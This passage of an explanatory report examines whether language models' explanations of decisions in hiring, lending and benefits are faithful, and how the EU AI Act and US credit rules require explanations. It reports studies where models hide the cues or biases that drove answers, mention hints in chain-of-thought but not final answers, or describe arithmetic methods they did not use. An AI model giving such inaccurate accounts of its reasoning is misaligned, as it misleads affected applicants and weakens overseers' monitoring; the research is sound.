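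Elize Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that a language model can give different outputs, and different explanations, each time it runs on the same input. Suppose a model rejects an application in 14 of 20 runs and accepts it in the other six. The application is the same each time, so an honest explanation of a rejection would have to include chance. Herrewijnen and colleagues also cite evidence that asking for explanations can make a model's predictions worse. An employer who adds "give your reasons" to the instructions may therefore change the model's decisions.

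A company that rents a model from its developer can see the text it sends and receives but can't inspect the calculation that connects them. It also may not be able to keep using the version it tested. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran one test on DeepSeek-R1 through a rental service and got a result almost twice as high as other researchers had the year before. An update to the model may partly explain the difference.

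The company can still change the text, run the model again several times and compare the results. Many tests of machine-written explanations use this method, which doesn't require access to the model's internal workings.

### The reason a model gives when asked

When a language model explains a decision, it predicts the text of the explanation as it would any other text, often with the decision already in its input. The stated reasons don't necessarily match the computation behind the decision, but they may, because the same network produced both the decision and the explanation.

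In a hypothetical case, a model rejects a CV "for lack of management experience". An analyst adds three years as a team leader and runs the new CV 20 times, and the model still rejects it 17 times. The analyst then removes an 18-month employment gap from the original CV instead, and the model rejects it only 5 times in 20 runs.

The two edited CVs clearly fared differently. If the model were equally likely to reject both, a difference this large would occur about once in 3,000 such tests. The exact rates are less certain. Seventeen rejections in 20 are consistent with a true rate of about 62% to 97%, and five in 20 are consistent with a rate of about 9% to 49%. The stated reason was poor advice, since an applicant who gained that experience would probably have been rejected again.

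The analyst can't yet conclude that the gap caused the rejection, because the unchanged CV hasn't been rerun. If the model rejects that CV in 18 of 20 runs, adding the line about leading a team made no measurable difference, while closing the gap made a large one. But if the model rejects it in only 6 of 20, closing the gap did almost nothing, the applicant was unlucky the first time, and the line about leading a team made rejection more likely.

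Suppose the number is 18. The lack of experience may still have counted, because the gap might be enough for a rejection by itself, however much experience the applicant had. To find out, the analyst would have to make both changes at once and see whether the rejections fall below five. Closing the employment gap also means putting something in it, and 18 more months of work would strengthen the CV for other reasons. The analyst could try several alternatives, such as a job, a course or parental leave. Even a thorough test would cover only one CV and one version of the model. It would not show how the network used the gap, or whether an employer ought to hold a gap against someone who spent it looking after a child.

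In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) ran larger tests of this kind at the bank BNY. They invented 100 clients, each described by 18 facts such as age, goals and assets, and had language models choose one of 13 financial advisers for each client. The model also had to name the three facts that had influenced it most. The researchers then changed one fact at a time to a very different value and ran the model three times. They defined a fact's necessity as the share of runs in which the model chose another adviser. To measure sufficiency, they hid the other 17 facts and counted how often the choice stayed the same. They tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and ran one, GPT-5.4, at four levels of reasoning.

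The first fact a model named usually mattered. Changing it led to a different adviser in 73% of runs, compared with 58% for the second fact and 48% for the third. But in about 58% of cases, by either measure, some fact the model hadn't named scored higher than at least one it had. On average, necessity was 56% for the three strongest unnamed facts and 58% for the three named ones.

These numbers probably make the explanations look somewhat worse than they are. Each fact had only three runs, so some scores will be high by luck, and the researchers compared the named facts with the highest-scoring of 15 others. On a second task, where the models rated the risk of a message that contained only three or four kinds of problem, they left out a more necessary one in 26% of cases. More reasoning seemed to help. GPT-5.4 omitted a fact with a higher sufficiency score in 76% of cases when it chose advisers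 without reasoning first, and in 40% at the highest reasoning setting.

One can also ask whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models cases from real datasets, such as whether an employee will leave or a patient has heart disease. Five other models then had to guess how the first one would judge a similar case, with and without having read its explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

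gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the guesses were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain would be 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. They fell short partly because the models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Even an observer who knew the model Qwen3-32B's most frequent answer to every question could have reached only 78%.

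Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would have helped as much as the model's own. They replaced each explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer, and the gains fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. The difference was small, but it appeared in all five families of models, so a model seems to have some information about its own decisions that an outsider lacks.

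Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five guessers got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle would have satisfied most readers who saw only the first case.

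### The chain of thought

Developers now train many language models to work through a problem in writing before they answer. One advantage of this chain of thought over a reason given afterwards is that it can affect the answer, because the model takes in its own text as it continues.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways in which a model's written reasoning can still be unfaithful. First, the model may settle on an answer before the reasoning starts and then write only to justify it. Researchers test for this by planting a cue and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Second, the model may need the extra computation that writing allows, although the words don't describe that computation. To test for this, researchers cut or damage the text and see whether the answer gets worse. Third, the choice of words may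 carry information that a reader can't see, so researchers reword the text and check the answer again.

Miles Turpin and colleagues made the planted cue well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The cues lowered the models' accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, yet in their written reasoning the models defended the wrong answers without mentioning the cues. On questions about people, the models also gave answers that fitted stereotypes and justified them on other grounds.

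Those models had no special training in reasoning. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested two that had. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so length and apparent care are not evidence of faithfulness.

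Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In one hint, a wrong answer was attributed to a Stanford professor. In another, the model was told that it had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation, and in a third, that someone had taken the answer from the answer key without permission. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 70% of those cases. The rate ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference. Models acknowledged the hint about the answer key in 79% of cases, but the hint about an earlier conversation in only 36%.

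These percentages depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. For the professor hint, the rate was 97% when Young used a method that accepted any telltale phrase, and 54% when a judging model had to find that the argument relied on the professor. A chain of thought can mention a hint in passing and then present the answer as the result of independent work. DeepSeek-R1's rate of 75%, compared with 39% in Anthropic's test, may also be partly due to more explicit hints and a more lenient judge. None of these figures should be treated as a fixed property of a model.

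A rejected applicant would normally see the final answer but not the chain of thought. By a rough count of keywords, Young found that the models mentioned the hint in about 88% of their chains of thought but only 29% of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and none of its final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the same gap. It also cites research on models' internal activity, which found that some models settle on an answer early and keep writing out reasoning for it.

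Employers can't always get the raw text either. Davies and Bearman accept that developers have reasons to withhold it, because competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information. They propose giving access to qualified outsiders such as governments and accredited researchers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has already received raw chains of thought from several developers under agreed terms.

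The newest models are not clearly better at explaining their decisions. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models and, in some situations, less faithful. The model can also do far more tasks without writing a chain of thought. Judging a CV is not hard for such a model, so its verdict may well depend little on the reasoning it writes down. Anthropic's recent tests still find unfaithful reasoning in Claude, though less of it in the more powerful models. According to Davies and Bearman, no leading developer publishes tests for all three faults.

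Exam questions with planted hints also differ greatly from loan and hiring decisions, and Mayne and colleagues expect such tests to become less informative as models stop following the hints. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden influences in more realistic decisions. They had seven models judge 1,336 pairs of CVs and job descriptions, 2,500 invented loan applications and 1,500 invented university applications. Another language model read a few of the files and suggested possible influences, such as gender or a formal writing style. The researchers made two versions of each file, one with more of the suggested quality and one with less. They counted an influence as hidden if it shifted decisions by more than chance would explain and the model cited it in at most 30% of the cases in which its decision changed.

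In the hiring task, several models favoured women or applicants with names associated with Black Americans by about 3 to 5 percentage points without disclosing it. One favoured applicants with better Spanish. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for members of minority religions, but mentioned religion in only 12% of the decisions that changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as decisive in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Neither text alone would give a reader reason to suspect that a sentence about religion had changed the decision.

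These effects are small, and most applicants would have got the same result either way. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or unfair, and an employer might have a good reason to prefer Spanish speakers. But a shift of a few points can affect many people when a model processes a million applications. Detecting it takes hundreds of paired files, because it is invisible in a single case and reading the explanations would not reveal it.

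### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal values don't have to rely on its own account of its decisions. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which they described as tracing "the chain of intermediate steps that a model uses" to turn a particular prompt into a response (quoted in Simon Willison, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*).

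To make one, the researchers first train a second network to imitate parts of the original. Its units, called features, are easier to interpret because many respond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas or a number ending in 9. The researchers run a single prompt and calculate how strongly each active feature affected the others and the final output. They then remove weak connections and group related features until a person can read the resulting diagram.

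A graph of the imitation could misrepresent the original model, just as a LIME explanation can. The researchers therefore suppress or replace a feature in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph showed a step for Texas between Dallas and Austin. Replacing the Texas features with those for California changed the answer to Sacramento. An experiment like this is much stronger evidence about the cause of an answer than any explanation the model could write.

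The same work includes an example of an unfaithful explanation. The model correctly added 36 and 59 by using one path to estimate the sum and another to find its last digit. When asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. That method is also correct, but the model hadn't used it.

The researchers said that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on one small model from 2024. These were their own test prompts, not real decisions about people. Even a successful graph captured only part of the computation, and a person needed hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words. An application file can run to thousands of words, so the share is likely to be much lower for an employer. The method also requires the model's weights, so a company that rents its model couldn't use the method on a rejected CV unless the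 developer did the work.

### Correct reasons that don't help

Some organisations let ordinary rules make the decision and use a language model only to explain it. This avoids the question of what went on inside the model, because anyone can check its explanation against the rules. But *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) showed that even a correct explanation can leave the person who receives it no better off.

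In one case, a family applies for public housing in the United States. They have savings above the $100,000 limit and own a home they could live in. Under the rules, either fact is enough for a refusal. Given the rules and the application, the model Gemma-4-12B explained that the family had too much money and cited the right regulation. If the family spends its savings and applies again, the agency will refuse again because of the home.

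Arunkumar V calls an explanation recourse-valid if changing the facts it cites could lead to approval. Write x for the application, D for the rules and C for the cited facts that the applicant could change without asking for something different. The explanation is valid if

there is an application y such that D(y) = approve, and y differs from x only in the facts in C

This holds only if C includes at least one fact from every independent reason for the refusal. The family's refusal has two such reasons, savings and the home, but the explanation covers only savings.

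The study used seven sets of rules. Four control access to computer systems, and three are simplified versions of the US rules on food stamps, public housing and student aid. Because the rules are exact, a program could work out every reason for every refusal. Arunkumar V sampled 210 refusals that had several reasons and 210 that had one, and collected 141,750 explanations from 20 language models prompted with various instructions. Under six of the seven sets of rules, citing one correct reason was almost never enough when several applied.

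With the standard instructions, five leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, gave valid explanations for 92% to 99% of refusals that had several reasons. The range was 44% to 97% for medium-sized open models and 23% to 70% for small ones. Four open models did much better when they could reason first. But when a refusal had four or more independent reasons, even the commercial models averaged only 84%.

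These figures are generous because they count an explanation as valid if at least one change to the cited facts would work, even one the explanation never suggests. Arunkumar V also had 13 of the models write to the applicant directly, then reran the rules with exactly the changes the models proposed. The advice worked in 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model.

A supervisor who checked only whether the reasons were true would have missed the problem. Arunkumar V asked three language models to judge the explanations, and they rated the reasons as correct or nearly correct in 84% to 89% of cases, whether or not the advice could work. GPT-6 Luna told good explanations from bad ones almost perfectly when asked instead whether acting on the explanation would lead to approval, but a weaker judge did only moderately well.

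The easiest remedy was to tell the model to list every rule behind the refusal. This raised the share of valid explanations by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models with room to improve. Calculating the reasons from the rules and giving them to the model worked even better, and three of the weaker models then averaged 95%. This second method seems the obvious choice for a benefits office, since the program that refuses the claim can also list its reasons, and the language model then only has to put them into plain words.

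The study has some limits. A language model identified which facts each explanation cited, although its results led to the same verdict as a human's in 95% of 200 checked cases. The refusals are combinations of facts drawn at random, so they don't show how often real claimants have several reasons against them. In the three benefits systems, between 45% and 86% of the refusals with several reasons rested on something the applicant couldn't change, such as citizenship, but the study didn't measure whether the models told applicants this. Its method also needs exact rules, and nobody has a complete list of the reasons a language model would reject a CV.

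### Do some groups get worse explanations?

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, May 2026) tested whether language models explain the same decision differently depending on a person's sex, race, age or religion. It used 80 invented situations from hiring, medicine, credit and criminal justice, each in two versions that differed only in signs of one or more of these traits. The prompt stated the decision, and the model only had to justify it. Five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced 400 pairs of explanations. A program then compared their length, number of separate reasons, tone, hedging, vocabulary and reading level.

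The two explanations in a pair differed by 30 words on average, and by about two school grades in reading difficulty. Veldanda reports that the differences on all eight measures were highly statistically significant. This is much weaker evidence of unequal treatment than it sounds, because the test only checked whether the size of the difference, regardless of direction, was greater than zero. Almost any two texts that aren't identical will differ in length. Changing one man's name to another man's might also have changed the letter's length by 30 words, and the study doesn't report such a comparison.

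The results that take direction into account are more informative. Veldanda gives 25 of them, and four are significant. Women got explanations 17 words longer than men's, with about one more reason. Muslims got between one and two fewer reasons than Christians, in text that was slightly harder to read. At the usual threshold, 25 tests would produce about one false alarm by chance. The result for Muslims also rests on only eight situations, all explained by all five models. It doesn't establish a general pattern, but it deserves a larger study. For race and age, none of the five measures showed a significant difference in either direction.

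The choice of model mattered a lot. Paired explanations from Qwen3 32B differed in length by 74 words, compared with 13 for Llama 3.3 70B, and Qwen sometimes wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several paragraphs about the other. The person who gets the shorter explanation has less to check and dispute, even if the decision was fair. Instructions to ignore personal characteristics, or to give everyone equally detailed explanations, did not significantly reduce the differences in length or tone in the two models Veldanda tried them on. An employer could avoid the worst cases by using a fixed form that asks for the same items about every applicant.

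### Keeping reasons as records

Many applicants would be worse off if employers responded to these problems by withholding machine-written reasons. "Lack of management experience" is a definite claim, and people can challenge it without knowing what happened inside the model. An applicant who has led a team for six years can point out that the model failed to account for this. A lawyer can ask why the job needs such experience, and whether the employer interviewed other people without it. A rejection without reasons gives them no specific claim to challenge. Appeal bodies ask human officials for reasons even though officials can also be sincerely wrong about their own motives.

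Pawar and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as "a set of testable claims" about the model's behaviour, not as a verified account of why it produced the output. To test those claims, the employer has to keep the exact text it sent, the model's version and settings, and the model's original reason. A reason generated months later by a newer version is a new guess about the earlier decision. Keeping the original also prevents the employer from asking repeatedly until the model produces a reason that is easy to defend.

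However, the applicant usually can't run the tests, and a plausible but false reason can do more harm than no reason if they base their plans on it. An employer that hasn't tested the reason should therefore not present it as advice. An employer that has tested it can report the result along with the reason, for example, that the model cited a lack of management experience but still rejected the CV in 17 of 20 runs after the analyst added that experience.

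## What does the EU AI Act require when a language model informs a decision?

An employer that rents a language model to screen applicants can store its answers and rerun a rejected CV, but another company trained the model, and a third may have written the recruitment software around it. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires these companies to give the employer information. The employer has to tell applicants that it uses the system, and Article 86 lets a rejected applicant ask for an explanation even if a human made the final decision. In July 2026 the EU postponed most of these duties to 2 December 2027, and it is unclear whether Article 86 already applies.

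Hiring was one of the cases the lawmakers had in mind. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* says one reason for the law is that "it is often not possible to find out why" an AI system made a decision. That makes it hard to tell whether the system has unfairly disadvantaged a job applicant.

### How information reaches the applicant

Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a deployer is an organisation, such as a bank or an employer, that uses one under its own authority. The Act's strictest rules are for high-risk systems, which include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. The list is exhaustive, so software that ranks tenants for a landlord falls under Annex III only if it fits a listed use, such as assessing creditworthiness.

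A language model by itself is a "general-purpose AI model", meaning one that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into their own systems. Article 53 requires the model's maker to give those companies a good understanding of what it can and cannot do. Annex XII lists the minimum information they must receive, much of which is about fitting the model into other software. The list includes the permitted uses, the licence, the number of parameters, the maximum length of an input, and the type and origin of the training data.

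Annex XII does not mention whether the model's stated reasons match its behaviour. A mismatch is surely a limitation, though, so a maker whose own tests find one arguably has to tell companies that will use the model to judge people. But the maker may protect its trade secrets, and most makers of open-source models are exempt from this duty. These rules have applied since August 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, makers of models that were on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply.

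A company that builds a recruitment product on a language model is the provider of a high-risk system. Under Article 13, it must design the product so that employers can interpret its output, and supply instructions on its accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", what the system can do to help explain its output. A provider that says its system cannot do this would have difficulty showing that employers can interpret the output.

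The provider must also write technical documentation covering the system's general logic, what it optimises for, and the main design choices with the reasons for them. Selbst and Barocas wanted developers to record much the same things. But the documentation is for the authorities and bodies that check compliance, and Article 86 doesn't entitle an applicant to see it.

Article 26(11) requires the employer to tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. This matters because people who have never heard of the system won't ask about it. A recital adds that the employer should mention the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation. However, the article itself only requires the employer to disclose that it uses the system, so one sentence on an application form might be enough.

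Some deployers, mainly public bodies, lenders and life or health insurers, will also have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. Most private employers will not need to do this. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is collecting comments until January 2027 on a template for these assessments.

### What Article 86 asks for

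The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the official text, gives a right to an explanation to anyone affected by a decision that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The person can ask only the deployer, so a job applicant can't use Article 86 to question the software company or the maker of the model. Under the GDPR, people can question SCHUFA directly.

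A recital describes the right more narrowly than the article does, as covering decisions based "mainly" on the system's output. An employer could argue that the right doesn't apply because the ranking was only one factor among several. That defence would be weak, because recitals only help to interpret articles, and reading "mainly" into the article would exclude people whom its own words include.

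The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, a condition that comes from the GDPR. Article 86 adds that the person must consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Because this depends on the person's own view, an employer can't refuse to explain a decision just because it thinks it treated everyone fairly. The employer could still dispute that the effect was significant, although that would be difficult if the applicant lost the chance of a job.

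If these conditions are met, the employer must give a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and the "main elements of the decision taken". Explaining the system's role presumably includes saying what it produced, at what stage, and what people then did with the result. It is much less clear what the "main elements" are.

On a narrow reading, the main elements of the decision are the employer's own grounds, such as having considered only the twenty highest-scoring applicants. On a broad reading, they also include why the system gave this applicant a lower score. The GDPR requires information about the "logic involved", but Article 86 has no such phrase, which supports the narrow reading.

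BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the federation of European consumer organisations, supports the broad reading. BEUC thinks the explanation should cover the specific data used and how the deployer used them and reached the result. It mainly argues that "meaningful" should mean the same as in CK's case, and cover whatever people need to use their other rights. It quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who wrote in 2019 that someone with a right to correct errors needs to see the errors, and someone with a right against discrimination needs to see which factors counted.

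BEUC's argument is convincing when the ranking determined the outcome, because an applicant who learns only that the score was too low has nothing to contest. It is less convincing when a recruiter read the CV and rejected it on other grounds, because those grounds are then the main elements of the decision and the reasons for the system's ranking may hardly matter. Neither reading clearly requires the employer to show that its criteria are good, although Górski thinks the European right to an explanation should include a legal justification.

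EU or national law can make exceptions to Article 86. The article doesn't mention trade secrets or set a deadline for answering, whereas the GDPR normally gives organisations a month. BEUC wants a short, fixed deadline for employers to give their reasons for refusing when they believe they don't owe an explanation.

### When a human makes the decision

The GDPR's right to an explanation doesn't apply when a human is meaningfully involved in the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act has no such limit, and human involvement makes little difference to whether a system is high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the classification depends only on whether the system's intended purpose includes one of the uses in Annex III. In one of the draft's examples, a tool that ranks job candidates is high-risk because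 its rankings are a primary input to recruiters' decisions, even though the recruiters are free to overrule it. Providers can't avoid the classification by splitting the work among several AI agents, because the draft treats the agents as one system if their joint output influences the decision.

The Act exempts systems that only do minor work, such as converting CVs into another file format. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so a tool that scores applicants should never qualify. But providers assess their own systems, and if a provider wrongly claims the exemption, applicants may never learn that they had a right to an explanation. Providers must enter exempted systems in an EU database. The Act would also have required them to summarise their grounds for the exemption there, but the amendments of July 2026 removed that requirement.

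Article 86 is narrower than the GDPR in another respect, because it covers only AI systems, which the Act defines as software that infers from its input how to produce an output. The European Commission says that a questionnaire with fixed scoring, for example, would not count as AI. If a manager chose the invented lender's weights by hand, its formula might therefore fall outside the AI Act, but the GDPR would still cover a refusal based only on the formula.

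Article 86 is also a fallback. It applies "only to the extent that" EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC takes this to mean that Article 86 does not apply if a person can get an explanation under the GDPR. The words "to the extent" also allow a more generous reading, in which Article 86 fills any gaps the GDPR leaves. The two laws would then divide hiring decisions roughly like this:

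| How the employer decides | GDPR | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI ranking rules out a CV that nobody reads | Explanation required | At most fills gaps |
| A recruiter approves whatever the AI recommends | Explanation required | At most fills gaps |
| A recruiter reads the CV and considers the ranking | Probably no explanation required | Explanation required |
| A fixed points formula rejects the CV automatically | Explanation required | Probably does not apply |

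The third row shows the main thing Article 86 adds. Even in that situation, the GDPR might apply if another company calculates the ranking and the recruiter draws strongly on it, as in the SCHUFA case.

### Does Article 86 already apply?

The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, took effect six days earlier. It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which now apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027. These sections contain Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, and the duties of providers and deployers in Articles 13 and 26. The amendment did not change the starting date of Chapter IX, which contains Article 86.

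One can therefore argue that Article 86 has applied since August 2026. The lawmakers named the sections they were postponing, and Article 86 is in none of them. They said they were postponing those sections because the technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up the authorities, but an employer needs neither to tell an applicant how it used a ranking. On this view, Annex III already defines clearly enough which systems Article 86 covers.

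The opposing argument is that Article 86 does not yet cover any system. On this view, Annex III only lists uses, and Article 6 makes systems for those uses high-risk, with some exemptions. Because Article 6 does not apply to these systems until December 2027, no recruitment tool is legally a high-risk system before then.

The closest thing to an official view is the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, which fit this second reading. The Commission wrote that the classification rule for Annex III "and the corresponding obligations" would move to December 2027. But it did not mention Article 86, and it acknowledged that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft was open for comments until late July. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, expected the final version by the end of the year, but none seems to have appeared by early December. The final version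 may not answer this question either, since the guidelines are about which systems are high-risk.

A transitional rule makes the dispute less important in practice. If a high-risk system was on the market before the postponed rules start in December 2027, Article 111(2) applies the Act to its operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. An employer using a recruitment system in December 2026 could therefore argue that Article 86, even if already in force, doesn't yet bind users of existing systems.

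This rule refers to the whole Act. The applicant could reasonably object that its purpose was to spare companies from redesigning and recertifying their products, and that answering a question requires neither. The recital on the rule does mention requirements and certification. Even so, an applicant in December 2026 would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone, and should also ask for an explanation under the GDPR.

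The same exemption will still matter after December 2027, because the European Parliament and Council specified that it covers every copy of a product if the first copy was on the market before the deadline and the design stays the same. An applicant in 2029 might therefore get no explanation because the software dates from 2026. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

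Products built on language models may lose this protection sooner, because developers often withdraw old models. Replacing the model seems like a significant change in the design of a tool that consists of little else, though a vendor might argue that it has only updated a component.

Another postponement is possible because the standards are still late. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, only one standard had come out by then. It covers how providers manage quality.

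### Ranking a thousand CVs

Suppose the rules apply in full and an employer receives 1,000 applications for one job. A rented language model compares each CV with the job description and returns a score out of 100 and a sentence of reasons. A recruiter reads the 20 highest-scoring CVs and interviews five people. One applicant scores 61, with the comment "limited management experience", and ranks 214th. The person in 20th place scores 84.

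Who the provider is depends on how the employer got the system. If the employer bought a finished recruitment product, the seller is the provider and the employer is only a deployer. If the employer's own staff wrote the instructions and connected the model to the application form, the employer has built a high-risk system for its own use. That makes it both provider and deployer, so it has to write the technical documentation itself.

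A recruiter might also paste the CVs into a general chatbot. The European Commission would then look at how the chatbot's maker presents it. If the maker advertises it for every kind of task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses are part of the chatbot's purpose and the maker is the provider of a high-risk system. Banning recruitment in the terms of service doesn't help a maker whose advertising encourages that use. But if the maker clearly excludes recruitment everywhere it describes the chatbot, an employer who uses it for recruitment has changed its purpose and becomes the provider.

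This last arrangement is probably the worst for the applicant. When a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider normally has to give the company documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and provide access for testing. Article 25(2) exempts original providers from this if they clearly specified that their system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The employer would then have all the duties of a provider without a right to the original provider's help.

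A company that builds a product on a rented model is in a better position, at least formally, because the amended Article 25(4) requires it to have a written agreement with the model's supplier about the information and technical access it needs. A large software company may be able to negotiate for access to the chain of thought or for advance notice of updates, but a small employer will probably have to accept the supplier's standard terms. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how these companies should share responsibility.

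None of the companies knows everything the applicant might ask about. The model's maker can study its internal workings, but doesn't know what the employer did with the scores. The seller of the recruitment product knows the instructions it gives the model, and can change details in a CV to see how the score changes. The employer knows the cutoff and who read which CV. If the employer controls the system's logs, it must keep them for at least six months. Article 86 sets no time limit for requests, so an applicant who asks after six months may find that the logs have been deleted.

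If the employer has kept its records, it can truthfully write something like this:

> A language model gave your CV 61 points out of 100. We read only the 20 highest-scoring CVs, the lowest of which scored 84, so nobody here read yours. The model also generated a comment that you had limited management experience. We have not tested whether this affected your score.

The first two sentences fully explain the AI system's role, and they require no knowledge of how the model works. The comment records what the model wrote. Without tests, the employer can't honestly say that it rejected the applicant *because of* limited management experience, since language models often leave out something that influenced them more.

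The applicant in 214th place may have a right to more than this letter. The ranking eliminated 980 people without anyone reading their CVs, so for them it was probably an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, even though a human chose whom to hire. The letter's "We have not tested" may well fall short of what the Court of Justice required in CK's case. If neither the employer nor its supplier can give a better answer, the employer should probably not use the ranking alone to eliminate people.

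A person read the other 20 CVs, so the 15 applicants whom the recruiter rejected without an interview would mainly rely on Article 86. The recruiter can give reasons, and others can compare these with the CVs. The ranking's role is harder to explain. If the recruiter saw the model's scores and comments while reading, the employer can report that, but the recruiter may not know how much these influenced the decision. If the employer hides them from the recruiter at this stage, it can truthfully say that the model only selected the 20 CVs.

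Suppose the applicant in 21st place scored 83, one point too few, and that ten reruns of the same CV produce scores between 79 and 88. Whether the recruiter read the CV then depended partly on chance. Chance is surely one of the main elements of this decision, but the employer will discover its role only by rerunning the CV, which Article 86 does not expressly require.

### From an explanation to a complaint

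BEUC wants people to ask for an explanation under Article 86 and then, if it suggests that someone broke the rules, complain under Article 85 to the national authority that enforces the Act. BEUC thinks the explanation should help people recognise breaches such as biased data, poor validation or a lack of human oversight.

This would work for some breaches. An applicant who learns that nobody at the employer read their application has good reason to ask what human oversight there was. But an employer rarely knows whether the training data were biased, and one applicant's result can't show it. An authority can ask the provider for its documentation. Under the amended Article 77, public bodies that enforce equality law can also get documents through that authority, so the applicant doesn't have to find the bias alone.

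BEUC also wants deployers to explain significant automated decisions without waiting for a request. This would help people who don't know that they can ask. But an employer with 980 letters to send might let the model write them all, and most of the applicants would then receive untested reasons. The employer could instead use one standard paragraph to tell everyone what role the system played, and test the reasons for those who want to know more.

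In January 2026, BEUC asked for official guidelines on Article 86, and it would like new legislation if the guidelines don't work. The amended Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers in Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, but doesn't list Article 86 among the subjects they must cover.

A deployer that breaks the rules in Article 26, for example by not telling applicants about the system, risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The 2026 amendments extended these fines to suppliers that withhold information they owe under Article 25. The fines do not cover Article 86, so the penalty for an employer that ignores a request for an explanation is uncertain and left to each EU country.

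## What do explanation duties outside the EU demand?

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give people reasons for refusing them credit. The duty arises from the refusal, so it applies whether a loan officer or a computer decided. Most newer laws outside the EU apply only when a computer plays a large enough part in the decision. They often require companies to disclose more about the system and less about their reasons for turning someone down.

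### Reasons for refusing credit

Congress added the duty to explain credit refusals to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending, in 1976. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, now issues the detailed rules, called Regulation B. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the duty is meant to discourage discrimination, because lenders know they must explain a refusal, and to help applicants improve their credit or correct a mistake.

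A lender must send its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must send an "adverse action notice" that either gives the specific reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. The lender has the same duty when it closes a customer's account, worsens the terms or refuses to raise a credit limit.

Under Regulation B, a lender may not simply cite its internal standards or write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. An American version of the invented lender therefore couldn't just write "your score was below 600", but would have to give a reason such as the missed payment. According to the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal one.

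This makes faithfulness a legal requirement, so a bank could not follow Gillian Hadfield's suggestion and give any legitimate reason that fits the facts.

The reasons can still be very short. A lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". With the 1980 scorecard that Selbst and Barocas cite, the shorter version could mislead applicants. Someone who had lived at their address for a year and read "length of residence" would probably stay there and reapply in a year, when they would get 27 points instead of 30.

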